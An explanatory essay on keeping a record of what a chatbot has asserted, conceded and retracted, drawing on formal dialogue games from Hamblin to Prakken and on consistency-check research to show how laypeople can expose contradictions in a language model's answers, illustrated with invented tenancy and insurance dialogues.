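# Tracking what a language model has asserted, conceded and retracted to expose contradictions in its answers

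## What a record of an AI's commitments is

A record of commitments is a running list of the statements that one party to a conversation has put forward, accepted or taken back. The idea comes from the study of argument. The philosopher Charles Hamblin described such lists in 1970 and called them "commitment-stores". Anyone can keep one for a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The main use of such a record is to expose contradictions, where the model's answers cannot all be true.

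Suppose a tenant has moved out of a flat and asks a chatbot about her deposit. She asks because the chatbot has, or seems to have, more information about housing law than she does. She cannot check its answers one by one because she does not know enough law to find the statute and read it with confidence.

She can't judge the answers well by how convincing they sound. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which people and language models debated British government policy while software tracked each side's commitments. A speaker lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. Crowdworkers who read excerpts ranked all nine model configurations above all 13 human debaters for persuasiveness. When ranked by debates won, the models placed much lower and the humans were competitive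 with them. The study covers one topic, student debaters and models as old as GPT-4o, so the rankings themselves deserve little weight for current systems. The gap between them is more relevant here, because the tenant sees only how persuasive the answers are.

She can, however, compare the answers with one another.

### Why comparing answers takes less knowledge

To compare two answers, a reader may need only to understand two sentences. Checking an answer against the world also requires access to the relevant part of the world and the skill to interpret it. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) gives an example in which a questioner asks someone whether he ever answers a question. He replies that he never does, and confirms, when asked, that this is his answer. He has now answered a question, so the questioner has exposed a contradiction while knowing nothing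 about him beyond what he has just said.

*Inconsistent Commitments and Commitment to Inconsistencies* (Krabbe, 1990) gives a messier example. Sue complains that Bill left a greasy spot on her book. Bill answers that he never borrowed the book, that the spot was already there, and that he returned the book spotless. A stranger who has never seen the book can tell that some part of this reply is false, but not which part. Krabbe points out that the reply isn't entirely worthless, since Bill might be able to substantiate one part of it, which would be enough to clear him.

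Less knowledge is not the same as none. "The patient takes no blood thinners" and "the patient takes warfarin" conflict only for a reader who knows what warfarin is. Complexity hides contradictions too. The logician Gottlob Frege published a whole system for deriving arithmetic from logic without noticing that it was inconsistent, and it took Bertrand Russell to show it. Krabbe adds that for sufficiently rich languages no mechanical test of consistency can exist. So a layperson with a record will catch the shallow contradictions and miss some of the deep ones. (Whether an absence of contradictions is any sign of truth is a separate question.)

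### Commitment and belief

A *commitment* is a statement that others can hold a speaker to because of what the speaker said in the dialogue, whether or not the speaker believes it. In a passage quoted in *A dialogue model of belief*, Hamblin wrote that a speaker's store of commitments "need not correspond with his real beliefs". The same paper compares a commitment to a videotaped confession. The tape is evidence that the suspect has committed himself to the statement that he killed the victim, but it may not help show whether he did, because people sometimes confess to things they haven't done.

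Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats a commitment as something that others infer from a person's words and conduct, rather than as a state of mind. His example is the trick question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is unfair to someone who has never admitted cheating, but may be fair to someone who admitted it ten minutes ago under cross-examination. We can tell which case applies from the history of the exchange, without knowing what either party believes.

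*Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) follows earlier work in counting as commitments both the conventional meaning of an utterance and what it implies in context. A chatbot that tells the tenant she "only needs to send an email" has committed itself to an email being enough. Walton also allows for "dark-side" commitments, which a listener can only surmise from someone's general position or past conduct. For example, a declared socialist who wants private firms to run the post office may be contradicting his own principles, even though he has stated none of them in the conversation. Including such commitments looks risky for a chatbot. The tenant has little to go on outside the conversation, and guesses about what the model "must" think would add supposed beliefs to a record of what it has said. For her purposes, the record should include only what the model has stated and what plainly follows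 from it.

There are good reasons to leave belief out of the record. Researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduces a test of honesty in AI systems, acknowledges. The paper is fairly sympathetic to the idea that they do. It cites work that found a representation of the game board inside a model trained on Othello, and it reports that larger models' answers to belief questions pass consistency checks more often. But even if models have beliefs, it is unclear which of them a given answer expresses. For *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers collected wrong answers that the models could recognise as wrong when asked separately. They then used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for a difference between its right and wrong answers, and found none. They concluded that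 the models "believed" their errors while producing them, contrary to what they otherwise knew. (They left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and often correct themselves on the way, so the finding may not carry over to many current systems.) A record avoids this problem because it lists both answers, and they conflict whatever the model believed when it gave them.

Software engineers had a similar problem long before chatbots. *A dialogue model of belief* describes a rule that allows a program to tell another program something only if the first program believes it. A programmer may be unable to tell what a program believes, so many researchers switched to commitments, which are public.

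A record of commitments cannot show that a model lied, because lying requires believing that the statement is false. Two conflicting commitments are as consistent with forgetfulness or a change of mind as with a lie.

The word "commitment" seems to mean less for a language model than for a person, and one may also object that a model cannot commit itself to anything. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* starts from the influential view that to assert something is to undertake a commitment to its truth, and undertaking sounds like something that persons do. Krabbe's analysis strengthens the objection. For him, each commitment binds someone, requires something, and carries a sanction for failing to live up to it. A professor who doesn't grade a paper has done her job badly, but nothing comparable happens to a chatbot. The word still means enough for keeping a record, since the tenant can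 herself adopt the rule of relying on neither of two statements by the model while they conflict and both still stand.

### Assertion, concession, retraction, reversal

Not every commitment arises in the same way. Take the tenant's conversation again.

An *assertion* is a statement the speaker puts forward and must defend if asked why: "The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit."

A *concession* is a statement by the other party that the speaker accepts, usually without a duty to defend it. The tenant says that she gave proper notice, and the model replies, "Yes, you gave proper notice." Krabbe illustrates the difference between conceding a claim and asserting it with Peter, who gets his opponent Olga to agree that the almanac is right and then asks her why she thinks so. The question is out of place because Olga only let Peter use the claim and never put it forward herself. The distinction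 matters with chatbots because they so easily agree with what users tell them. If the tenant later tells her landlord that an AI confirmed her notice, the only source for that confirmation is her own statement.

A *retraction* is an explicit withdrawal of an earlier statement, such as "I said 30 days. That was wrong, and I withdraw it." Withdrawing a statement does not assert its opposite, so after this retraction the model has no commitment on the number of days until it gives another figure.

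In a *silent reversal*, the speaker contradicts an earlier statement without withdrawing it. For example, a speaker who has said that the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit later says, "The landlord has 14 days to return the deposit," and doesn't mention the 30 days.

An *inconsistent set* is a group of statements that cannot all be true together, even if no two of them conflict. One example is "Landlords with fewer than five flats are exempt from the deposit rules", "Your landlord has three flats" and "The deposit rules apply to your landlord". Any two of these can be true together, so a reader who compares answers only in pairs will miss the contradiction.

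### Four things that look alike

When the tenant finds "30 days" near the top of the conversation and "14 days" near the bottom, she has not necessarily found a contradiction. Aristotle's law of contradiction, which Krabbe quotes, is that the same attribute cannot at once belong and not belong to the same thing and in the same relation. This is more careful than the popular version, because it recognizes that two sentences that seem to clash can be compatible if they concern different times, things or relations.

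In a *contradiction*, none of the qualifiers reconciles the two figures. Both concern the same deposit under the same law on the same date, "days" means the same in both, and the model has withdrawn neither. A silent reversal is a contradiction between statements made at different times.

In an *announced correction*, the model gives 30 days, then says this was a mistake and gives 14. One of the two figures is still wrong, but the model is now committed only to the second. Counting this as a contradiction would penalise the model for correcting itself, which is what we want an honest speaker to do. Krabbe remarks that a person who never retracts, even when faced with cogent arguments, would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant. The new figure may still be no better than the old one, particularly if the model changed it because the tenant complained.

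After a *change of context*, both statements still hold. For example, the tenant might mention halfway through that the flat is across the state line, or that she moved out after a new law took effect, and the second answer responds to the new fact. The record should list each figure with the conditions under which it holds. There is no conflict if the new condition came up before or with the second answer. But if the model adds it only after the tenant points out the clash ("the 30 days were for furnished flats"), the first statement was too broad, and narrowing it amounts to a partial retraction. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) allows for such narrowing in a system with the roles reversed, where a language model challenges a human expert. The expert can respond to an alleged conflict by retracting a statement, refining one to remove the conflict, or disputing that there is a conflict.

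Finally, answers can *differ only in wording*. "30 days" and "six weeks" are the same answer if the 30 days are working days. Two answers can also both give "30 days" and mean different things, if one period starts at the end of the lease and the other at the return of the keys. Matching strings of text will get both cases wrong. The debate platform of Robinson and colleagues therefore uses a language model to decide whether two statements mean the same thing, which handles paraphrase better but adds a second model that can make mistakes.

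### What the record adds to the transcript

A chat transcript gives the exact words, their order and who typed them, which settles disputes about what was said. It does not show the current status of each statement, who introduced it, or what it depends on. A sentence that the model withdrew twenty messages ago looks the same as one it still stands by. A record of commitments adds this information, and it should be open to both parties, as dialogue games generally require according to *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025). The transcript is still needed alongside the record. *VISTA* (2025) reports a test on 250 dialogues in which a model's turn contradicted an earlier one and 250 in which none did. Checking claims without the full dialogue could fail almost completely; with the dialogue restored, the checking models found contradictions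 they had previously missed. The list of claims already extracted seemed to help weak checking models most, presumably because they have trouble finding the relevant earlier statement in raw conversation. Tired human readers may well have the same trouble, though the test did not include human readers.

Here is a record of the tenant's conversation, in the version where the model openly withdrew its first figure:

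| No. | Statement | Introduced by | Model's move | Status | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You gave proper notice. | Tenant | Concession | Current | – |
| 2 | The landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. | Model | Assertion | Withdrawn | – |
| 3 | Landlords with fewer than five flats are exempt from the deposit rules. | Model | Assertion | Current | – |
| 4 | Your landlord has three flats. | Tenant | Concession | Current | – |
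| 5 | The deposit rules apply to your landlord. | Model | Assertion | Current | – |
| 6 | The landlord has 14 days to return the deposit. | Model | Assertion | Current | 5 |

The model has withdrawn one of its two figures for the deadline, so they no longer conflict. But lines 3, 4 and 5 cannot all be true. If the model retracts line 5, line 6 is no longer supported either, and the tenant has no deadline to quote to her landlord.

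To use such a record, someone first has to decide which moves add a statement to the list and which remove it. The questioner then chooses questions whose answers could conflict if something is wrong, splits the free-text replies into separate entries, and checks the entries for inconsistent sets. Finally, the questioner has to judge the result. In the tenant's case, the check shows that at least one of three statements is false, and she still has to decide which of them, if any, to believe.

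## The rules for entering and withdrawing a statement

Anyone who keeps a record of statements needs rules for adding and removing them. If the chatbot tells the tenant that it "may have been wrong about the 30 days", she has to decide whether it has withdrawn the figure. Without a rule, she will probably decide based on which figure she prefers.

Philosophers have written such rules as dialogue games since Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). A *dialogue game* lists the moves that speakers may make and what each move does to their commitment stores. Hamblin built his games to explain fallacies, and course notes from McMaster University give begging the question as an example. Formal logic cannot explain what is wrong with a circular argument, because the argument may be valid, but Hamblin could describe it as a breach of the rules of a conversation.

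As in chess, the rules determine only which moves are legal, and the players must work out which of those are good. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main dialogue games and makes the same distinction.

### The basic moves

Prakken finds the same few moves throughout the literature and considers their effects on the store uncontroversial. In the table, C is the speaker's store before the move, p is any statement, and S is a set of statements the speaker offers as reasons. The sign ∪ adds statements to a set, and − removes them.

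| Move | What the speaker does | Speaker's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| claim p | Asserts p | C ∪ {p} |
| why p | Asks for reasons for p | C |
| concede p | Accepts p | C ∪ {p} |
| retract p | Gives up commitment to p | C − {p} |
| p since S | Gives S as reasons for p | At least C ∪ S |

There is also a move for asking whether the other party thinks that p is true.

The last row of the table includes "at least" because the games treat arguments differently. In some, a speaker who argues for p also becomes committed to p. In others, the speaker becomes committed to the link "if S, then p". Suppose a chatbot says that a policy covers some damage because the pipe burst suddenly. If it later agrees that the pipe burst suddenly but denies that the policy covers the damage, those two statements contradict each other only given the link, so the link is worth recording.

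The new store depends only on the latest move and the previous store, so the tenant can update her record after each reply without going back to the beginning.

Prakken distinguishes retracting a commitment from merely declaring that one has none. If a chatbot has never mentioned a deadline, the answer "I don't know the deadline" retracts nothing. If it gave the deadline as 30 days an hour earlier, the same answer removes that figure from its list of commitments. "I may have been wrong" falls between a retraction and a hedge, so the tenant should ask the model whether it withdraws the figure.

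### Who becomes committed

The designers of these games agree much less about whose store a statement should enter. In *What Hamblin's Formal Dialectic Tells About the Medieval Logical Disputation*, Pavlova (2017) describes the moves in Hamblin's main game, the "Why-Because system with questions". A speaker can make a statement, declare "no commitment" to one or more statements, ask a question, ask why, or demand that the other party resolve a conflict. Making a statement adds it to both the speaker's and the hearer's stores, with some exceptions. On Pavlova's reading, asking "A or B?" also adds "A or B" to both stores, again with exceptions. Declaring "no commitment" deletes the statement from the speaker's own store.

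This rule would make a record of a chatbot's commitments unreliable. If the tenant asks whether the deadline is 14 or 30 days, the rule would immediately commit the model to the claim that it is one or the other. If the deadline is actually 21 days, the record now contains an error that came from the tenant's question.

*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) describes a dialogue game called DC, in which players can make claims, challenges, questions, retractions and resolve demands. Its rules treat silence as consent. Prakken explains that a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker, and that the hearer can end this commitment only by challenging the claim. If the speaker offers q as a reason for p, "if q, then p" also goes into both players' commitment stores.

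A chatbot's silence is very weak evidence that it accepts a statement, unlike the silence of two people arguing, who usually object to what they don't accept. A user may paste in a complaint letter with forty statements and get a reply about one of them, and it would be absurd to hold the model to the other 39. Treating silence as agreement is just as bad for the user. The tenant would become committed to every sentence of a long answer that she asked for because she couldn't judge the matter herself.

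In DC, as described by Prakken and by Yuan, Moore and Grierson, a challenge changes both parties' stores. When one party asks "why p?", p goes into the store of the party who has to answer. In the challenger's own store, the challenge replaces p. Recording the challenge prevents circular arguments. Suppose Wilma claims p, Bob asks why, Wilma answers q, and Bob asks why q. Wilma may not answer p, because Bob's challenge to p is still on record. A user can apply this rule to a language model without adopting the rest of DC. If the model cites a statute to support a 14-day deadline, then defends its reading of the statute by repeating that the deadline is 14 days, the user can reject the second answer.

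Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), dropped the idea that silence commits anyone. In their main game, PPD, each party has one list of assertions and another of concessions. The parties declare their first assertions and concessions before the game begins. They can then challenge, give arguments, concede, ask questions, demand that the other party resolve a conflict, and retract. Retracting an assertion and retracting a concession are separate moves. Each turn must respond to everything the other party put forward in the previous turn, including the unstated link in an incomplete argument.

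Prakken tests this requirement on a dispute about whether Paul's car is safe. Paul says it is safe because it has an airbag. Olga wants to agree about the airbag and then argue that the car is unsafe, but PPD requires her to first concede or challenge the premise "if the car has an airbag, it is safe". If she concedes it, she loses, because her concessions then imply Paul's claim. If she challenges it, Paul has to defend it. The rule makes evasion difficult, which is useful when the other party is a chatbot. But chatbots write long answers, and a user who had to accept or challenge every premise in them would soon give up.

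Prakken's own games, which he published in 2000 and 2005, give the parties more room. Apart from the opening claim, every move either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. Asking "why p?" attacks the claim that p, and giving a reason attacks the question. Conceding and retracting are surrenders. The rules then determine after each move who is ahead. Paul's claim stands when he makes it, falls when Olga asks why, and stands again when he mentions the airbag, until she finds a new attack. Either party can leave an attack unanswered and return to it later. (PERSUASIO, a software system from 2026, implements Prakken's rules.)

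Prakken points out that these games suit a debate better than a cross-examination. For example, a witness says that the suspect was at home with him that day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and he says yes to both. Then she asks whether all students are away during the summer holiday. Her first two questions don't attack anything when she asks them, so a game where each move must attack or surrender doesn't allow them. Someone looking for contradictions in a chatbot's answers will ask many such preliminary questions. DC and PPD both allow them, but Prakken says the resulting conversations are less coherent.

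The simplest rule for recording a model's commitments is also the best one. A statement enters the model's list only when the model asserts it or expressly accepts it, and nothing the user says or asks can put it there.

### Strict and permissive conversations

PPD is a permissive game paired with a strict one, RPD, which is in the tradition of the logician Paul Lorenzen. The parties use RPD only to find out what follows from commitments they already have. In a permissive conversation people explore what they really think about a question and may change their minds as they go, whereas in a strict one they deal with a single issue on the basis of what they have clearly said, and nobody retracts anything until it is over.

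Krabbe describes how a strict conversation can take place inside a permissive one. Suppose Xavier won't concede a statement that Yvonne thinks plainly follows from his position. She can demand a strict exchange about that point alone. If she wins, he must concede the statement. When the permissive conversation resumes, he can retract it only if he also retracts at least one of the concessions she used to win.

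A user can do something similar with a chatbot that denies an obvious conflict. He asks it to hold three of its statements fixed and answer only whether a fourth follows from them. Afterwards the model may reconsider any of the three, but it has to specify which.

Walton and Krabbe also have rules for the dark-side commitments mentioned earlier. Explicit commitments are on the *light side*. In one of Walton's earlier games, if a player declares "no commitment" to a statement that is in fact on his dark side, the statement moves to his light side, where his opponent can use it as a premise. Krabbe suggests that once such a commitment has been revealed, the speaker might not be allowed to retract it for the rest of the conversation. Both rules assume that a speaker's dark side is a definite set of propositions, and Walton says that it is, even if neither party can see it. Nobody can consult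 such a set for a language model. Prakken leaves dark-side commitments out of his account of PPD because a speaker may be unaware of his own, which makes them hard to model on a computer.

### When the store becomes inconsistent

Hamblin does not require a store to be consistent, so a speaker can be committed to both a statement and its negation. Nothing happens until the other party notices and points out the contradiction.

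A store should be able to hold contradictory statements, because it is supposed to show what somebody has said, and people do contradict themselves. Yamada (2012), in *Dynamic Logic of Propositional Commitments*, builds a formal logic of assertion and concession and leaves out the axiom that would make every speaker's commitments consistent. With that axiom, the logic could not describe a speaker who asserts something and later asserts its opposite. Speakers also can't always meet a consistency requirement. Frege couldn't have met it, since he didn't know that his system was inconsistent. And if the rules guaranteed consistency, nobody would need a move for exposing contradictions.

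That move is the *resolve demand*, which Hamblin called "Resolve". It doesn't change any store by itself. Krabbe reports that a speaker committed to both S and not-S must respond by declaring "no commitment" to one of them, but can choose which.

Pavlova works through an example from Boethius, a philosopher of late antiquity, about whether existing things are good. One player, Black, has agreed that things tend toward the good, that they are not good in themselves, and that everything tends toward what is like it. Black also agrees that if the second and third of these statements are true, the first is false. Black's position is now inconsistent, but no statement in it directly negates another. So White asks whether things tend toward the good. Black says that they don't, and is now committed to both a statement and its negation. White, having done most of the work by making the conflict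 explicit, then demands a resolution, and Black withdraws the original statement that things tend toward the good.

In DC, a player can demand a resolution whenever the other player's commitments are "immediately" inconsistent, meaning that a very short inference reveals the conflict. The commitments need not include a statement and its exact negation. In Prakken's example, p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" immediately imply q but not r. The restriction to immediate inferences allows for people's limited time and attention for reasoning. A player can also demand a resolution if the other player challenges or withdraws something that their own commitments immediately imply. The other player must then either accept the statement or give up one of the commitments that imply it.

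PPD keeps the resolve demand and adds a duty that applies even when no one has made that demand. If a speaker's commitments imply something the other party has asserted, the speaker must concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it.

Prakken's system from 2000 is stricter than any of these. Each move must leave the speaker's commitments consistent, so a contradiction is an illegal move. A user probably couldn't apply this rule to a chatbot, because the model will produce the contradictory sentence regardless. The user must then either leave the sentence out of the record, which hides the contradiction he was looking for, or write it down, as Hamblin's rule already requires.

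| Game | Moves | Whose store a statement enters | When a store becomes inconsistent | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin's Why-Because game | State, declare no commitment, question, ask why, demand resolution | The speaker's and usually the hearer's | The other party may demand resolution | Free |
| Mackenzie's DC | Claim, challenge, question, retract, demand resolution | The speaker's and the hearer's | The other party may demand resolution if the conflict is immediate | Free, but open to a resolve demand if other entries immediately imply the statement |
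| Walton and Krabbe's PPD | Challenge, argue, concede, question, demand resolution, retract an assertion, retract a concession | The speaker's, as an assertion or a concession | The other party may demand resolution | Only if the speaker's other commitments no longer imply the statement |
| Prakken's own games | Claim, ask why, give reasons, concede, retract | The speaker's | In the 2000 version, no legal move leads there | A way to surrender to a challenge |

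Letting a store be inconsistent is risky because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Yamada treats speakers as committed to all the logical consequences of what they have said, and he accepts that someone who asserts both a statement and its negation is committed to everything. He finds it reasonable to hold people responsible for the consequences of their words, since a rational speaker who dislikes a consequence can withdraw something. But one contradiction about a deposit would then commit the chatbot to every unrelated statement as well, and the record would be useless until someone repaired it. A user can avoid this by listing only what the model has said and working out consequences a step or two at a time, much as in DC.

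### An invented insurance dialogue

The following conversation is about an insurance policy that I'll call invented because it is: no real insurer's terms lie behind it. A homeowner has water damage and asks a chatbot whether he can claim. The record has four possible entries:

1. The policy does not cover damage from gradual leaks.
2. A leak that lasts more than 14 days is gradual.
3. The homeowner's leak lasted 21 days.
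4. The policy covers the damage from the homeowner's leak.

| Turn | Speaker | Move | Content | Model's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Homeowner | Question | Does the policy cover gradual leaks? | None |
| 2 | Model | Assertion | It does not. | 1 |
| 3 | Homeowner | Question | When is a leak gradual? | 1 |
| 4 | Model | Assertion | When it lasts more than 14 days. | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Homeowner | Assertion | His leak lasted 21 days. | 1, 2 |
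| 6 | Model | Concession | It accepts the 21 days. | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | Homeowner | Question | Does the policy cover his damage? | 1, 2, 3 |
| 8 | Model | Assertion | It does. | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 9 | Homeowner | Resolve demand | Entries 1 to 4 cannot all be true. Which does the model withdraw? | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 10 | Model | Retraction | It withdraws entry 4. | 1, 2, 3 |

The 21 days enter the model's commitments at turn 6, when the model accepts them. Under the rules of DC, they would have entered at turn 5, when the homeowner mentioned them.

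After turn 8 the four entries are inconsistent, although any three of them can be true together. A strict referee of DC might still reject the resolve demand at turn 9, because reaching the contradiction takes two inferences, like getting from p to r in Prakken's illustration. The leak lasted longer than 14 days, so it was gradual, so the policy does not cover the damage. The homeowner would first have to ask whether his leak was gradual. If the model says yes, the conflict with entries 1 and 4 is immediate. The extra question is worth asking even when no referee insists on it, because it makes the conflict harder to evade. If the model says no, the homeowner learns that it doesn't apply its own definition.

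Withdrawing any one of the four entries would have satisfied the resolve demand. If the model had withdrawn entry 2, the homeowner could still have hoped for a payout, but he would no longer know what "gradual" means in his policy. He should not accept the withdrawal of entry 3, because he knows how long his kitchen was wet and the model doesn't. Krabbe and Prakken both provide for statements like this one. Krabbe calls a concession an *axiom* when both parties agree that it holds for the whole conversation, and a party who rejects it is in effect leaving the conversation. Prakken allows a game to have a fixed *context* of undisputed knowledge. The homeowner can put the facts of his case there, and correct them himself if he finds that he misremembered.

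After turn 10, the model still hasn't said that the policy excludes the homeowner's damage. But entries 1 to 3 imply that it does, and if the homeowner asserted this, PPD's rules would require the model to concede it or withdraw one of the three entries.

### Never, freely or at a price

Turn 10 is possible only because the rules let the model take something back. Not all games do.

Hamblin also formalised a medieval form of disputation, which he called the Obligation game, in which players can never withdraw a statement. An opponent lays down some facts and a thesis, then puts forward a series of statements. The respondent must accept each statement or its negation, and each answer is added to the store. The opponent wins if the store becomes inconsistent, and the respondent wins if it stays consistent until time is up. In Pavlova's reconstruction of the argument from Boethius, the respondent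 loses after four rounds, and she traces the mistake to the first. The facts and the thesis already conflicted, given the common assumption that what is good only "by participation" is not good in itself, so no later answer could have saved the respondent's position.

A ban on retraction makes sense for some purposes. Walton mentions the *inquiry*, a type of dialogue in which the parties try to prove something step by step from premises they have already established. They want to avoid having to go back, so they generally don't permit retractions.

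If the rules ban withdrawing statements, a chatbot that openly replaces 30 days with 14 ends up with both figures in its store, and so does one that changes the figure without saying so. Both changes count as contradictions because the record doesn't distinguish an open correction from a silent reversal. A model that gives a wrong answer at the start and sticks to it scores better than either. Anyone who used this score to choose between models, or to train one, would be rewarding models for not correcting their mistakes.

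In Hamblin's Why-Because game, by contrast, players can withdraw whatever they like without penalty. Krabbe and Walton both see this as a defect. Walton points out that a player could answer "no commitment" to every question, and the game has no rule for winning or losing to discourage this. Krabbe objects that a player can admit a premise, wait while the other player builds an argument on it, and then doubt it again. If this keeps happening, nobody can build a case. But he also thinks retraction is indispensable. A dispute ends well when one party gives up a claim or a doubt, so every successful discussion contains at least one retraction.

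His answer is to allow retraction and attach a price to it. The price is mostly further retraction. In one of his examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because according to John the almanac says so. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. Her question has become pointless, since John's word mattered only as a way of finding out what the almanac said. Krabbe therefore has Peter's retraction take out the whole argument from the almanac, including the part about John, along with anything Peter had said in support of the part he gave up. Peter's claim about the skating weather stays, and it now rests on the weather reports. (A comment by Chris Reed persuaded Krabbe to limit the rule to reasons that work only in combination. If Peter had given two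 independent reasons, he could lose one and keep the other.)

Similarly, a speaker who has accepted all the premises of an argument must accept its conclusion or withdraw one of the premises. If that premise follows from other statements he has accepted, he must withdraw one of those too, and so on. He may eventually have to withdraw a commitment he needs for his own case.

Krabbe says that a speaker need not give a reason for retracting an assertion, because he is giving in and there is no point in making him argue for that. He must give a reason when he withdraws a *presumption*, which is something that counts as accepted until evidence turns up against it. If Bruce usually trusts the almanac and suddenly refuses to, Wilma may ask him why.

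### What a withdrawal leaves behind

Taking a statement off the list doesn't always end the commitment to it, because other entries may still imply it. Suppose the chatbot had told the homeowner outright that the policy excluded his damage, and he then persuaded it to withdraw that statement. If entries 1 to 3 were still on the list, they would still imply that the damage was excluded.

A similar problem arises in belief revision, the theory of how an ideally rational person should change her mind. The classic theory is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In AGM, giving up a belief is called *contraction*, and afterward the remaining beliefs must no longer imply that belief, unless it is a logical truth. So a person who believes p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" can't give up r without also giving up at least one of those three.

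Yamada shows that withdrawing an assertion differs from contraction. In his logic, a speaker who withdraws p has the commitments she would have had if she had never asserted p but had made all her other assertions. If she has also asserted q and "if q, then p", she is still committed to p. But Girle (1997), in *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores*, claims that withdrawal and contraction are essentially the same process. The disagreement seems to be largely about which withdrawal rule one has in mind. Hamblin's "no commitment" deletes only the statement the speaker names, which fits Yamada's account. PPD accepts a retraction only if the speaker's other commitments no longer imply the statement, which is very close to contraction.

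Someone keeping a record of a chatbot's statements should delete only what the model has withdrawn, as in Yamada's logic. To carry out a contraction, the homeowner would have to decide for the model which of entries 1 to 3 it no longer stands by, which would mix his opinions with the model's statements. It is better for him to point out that the three entries still imply what the model has just withdrawn, and leave the choice to the model. In Yamada's logic, one withdrawal also cancels every earlier assertion of the same statement, so a model that has given the 30-day figure five times needs to withdraw it only once. If the model gives the figure again later, that is a new assertion.

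### A retraction rule for chatbots

A rule that allows retraction with a consequence suits the questioning of a model best, with some changes. The model may withdraw any of its own assertions at any time, but it must do so explicitly. In a formal game, a retracted statement disappears from the store. Here, the record marks the entry as withdrawn and keeps it visible, because the tenant will want to know that the model has given three different deadlines, even if it has properly withdrawn two of them.

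The user then looks for entries that depended on the withdrawn one. Suppose that after turn 8 the chatbot had also told the homeowner that the insurer would pay for his new floor, and gave entry 4 as its reason. With free retraction, the statement about the floor would remain in the record after turn 10, and he might order the floor. Krabbe's own rule would also leave it there, because the rule removes the reasons in a failed argument but keeps the conclusion, since the speaker may find a better argument for it. So the user should mark the statement as unsupported and ask the model to give a new reason for it or withdraw it.

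He should also ask why the model changed its answer. A chatbot needs a different rule from Krabbe's here, because Krabbe's retracting speaker gives in to an opponent who wanted him to, whereas the homeowner mainly wants to know which answer is right. Models sometimes retract an answer just because a user pushes back, and such a retraction tells him little about which answer is right. The withdrawal should take effect even if the explanation is poor, since otherwise he would be holding the model to something it no longer asserts. But if the model gives a new answer, it has to defend that answer when he asks, as it would any other assertion.

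## Asking questions whose answers can conflict

To find a contradiction, the tenant has to ask questions whose answers are logically connected. Suppose she asks the chatbot how long her landlord has to return the deposit, how to word a complaint, and which court would hear her case. All three answers could be wrong and her record would still contain no contradiction, because none of them implies anything about the others.

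A *consistency check* is a group of questions whose true answers must satisfy some rule, whatever those answers are. If a model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives this general form. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The questioner can apply this rule without knowing anything about Argentina's team.

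The same approach works on systems that are better than any human at their task. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, but the rotation changed Leela's estimate of a player's chances by up to 69%. Large discrepancies occurred in fewer than one position in a thousand, but each one shows a serious misjudgement that no human player could have found by evaluating the position directly.

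### Six checks a layperson can write

The tenant can write all of the following without a law book. The model's answers are invented.

| Check | First question | Second question | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | How many days does the landlord have to return the deposit? | How long can a landlord take to pay a deposit back? | Both answers give the same period. |
| Negation | Must the landlord return the deposit within 14 days? | May the landlord take longer than 14 days? | One answer is yes and the other is no. |
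| Parts and whole | How much of my deposit of 1,200 may the landlord keep for cleaning, and how much for the carpet? | How much should I get back in total? | The three amounts add up to 1,200. |
| Consequence | When do the 14 days start? ("When you return the keys.") | I returned the keys on 3 March. What is the last day for payment? | The answer is 17 March. |
| Converse | Which form do I use to claim the deposit? ("Form 12.") | What is Form 12 for? | The answer includes claiming a deposit. |
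| Deciding condition | What decides whether the period is 14 or 30 days? ("Whether the flat was furnished.") | How long is the period for a furnished flat? And for an unfurnished one? | The two periods differ. |

Each check depends on its questions being logically related in the way the tenant assumes. If two wordings differ in meaning, she will blame the model for a contradiction that she created herself. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 reword forecasting questions and removed the invalid rewordings by hand, but they warn that they may have missed some.

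A question's negation must cover every case the original leaves out. For example, "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" is paired with a question about "less than or equal to half". If the second question had used "under half", a model could have answered no to both without contradicting itself, because the Senate has 100 members and could split evenly.

Converses also need care, because a statement can be true when its converse is false. "All landlords with fewer than five flats are exempt" does not imply that all exempt landlords have fewer than five flats. The check in the table works because it asks about the same relation between a form and its purpose in the reverse direction.

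To test a deciding condition, the questioner changes one fact and keeps the rest. Fluri and colleagues did this with bail decisions, giving GPT-3.5 a suspect's record and then better or worse versions of it. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. We can tell that these pairs of decisions are inconsistent without knowing the right decision in any of the cases.

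When the answers are probabilities, they can break a rule by a little or a lot. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite 50%, the second forecast implies a 50% chance for the event, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Fluri and colleagues use this gap as their measure. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instead calculates what a trader could earn from the mismatch, whether or not the event happens, by replacing the two forecasts with a consistent pair. If F(P) is the forecast for the event and F(¬P) the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

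−2 log( √(F(P) × (1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(¬P)) ).

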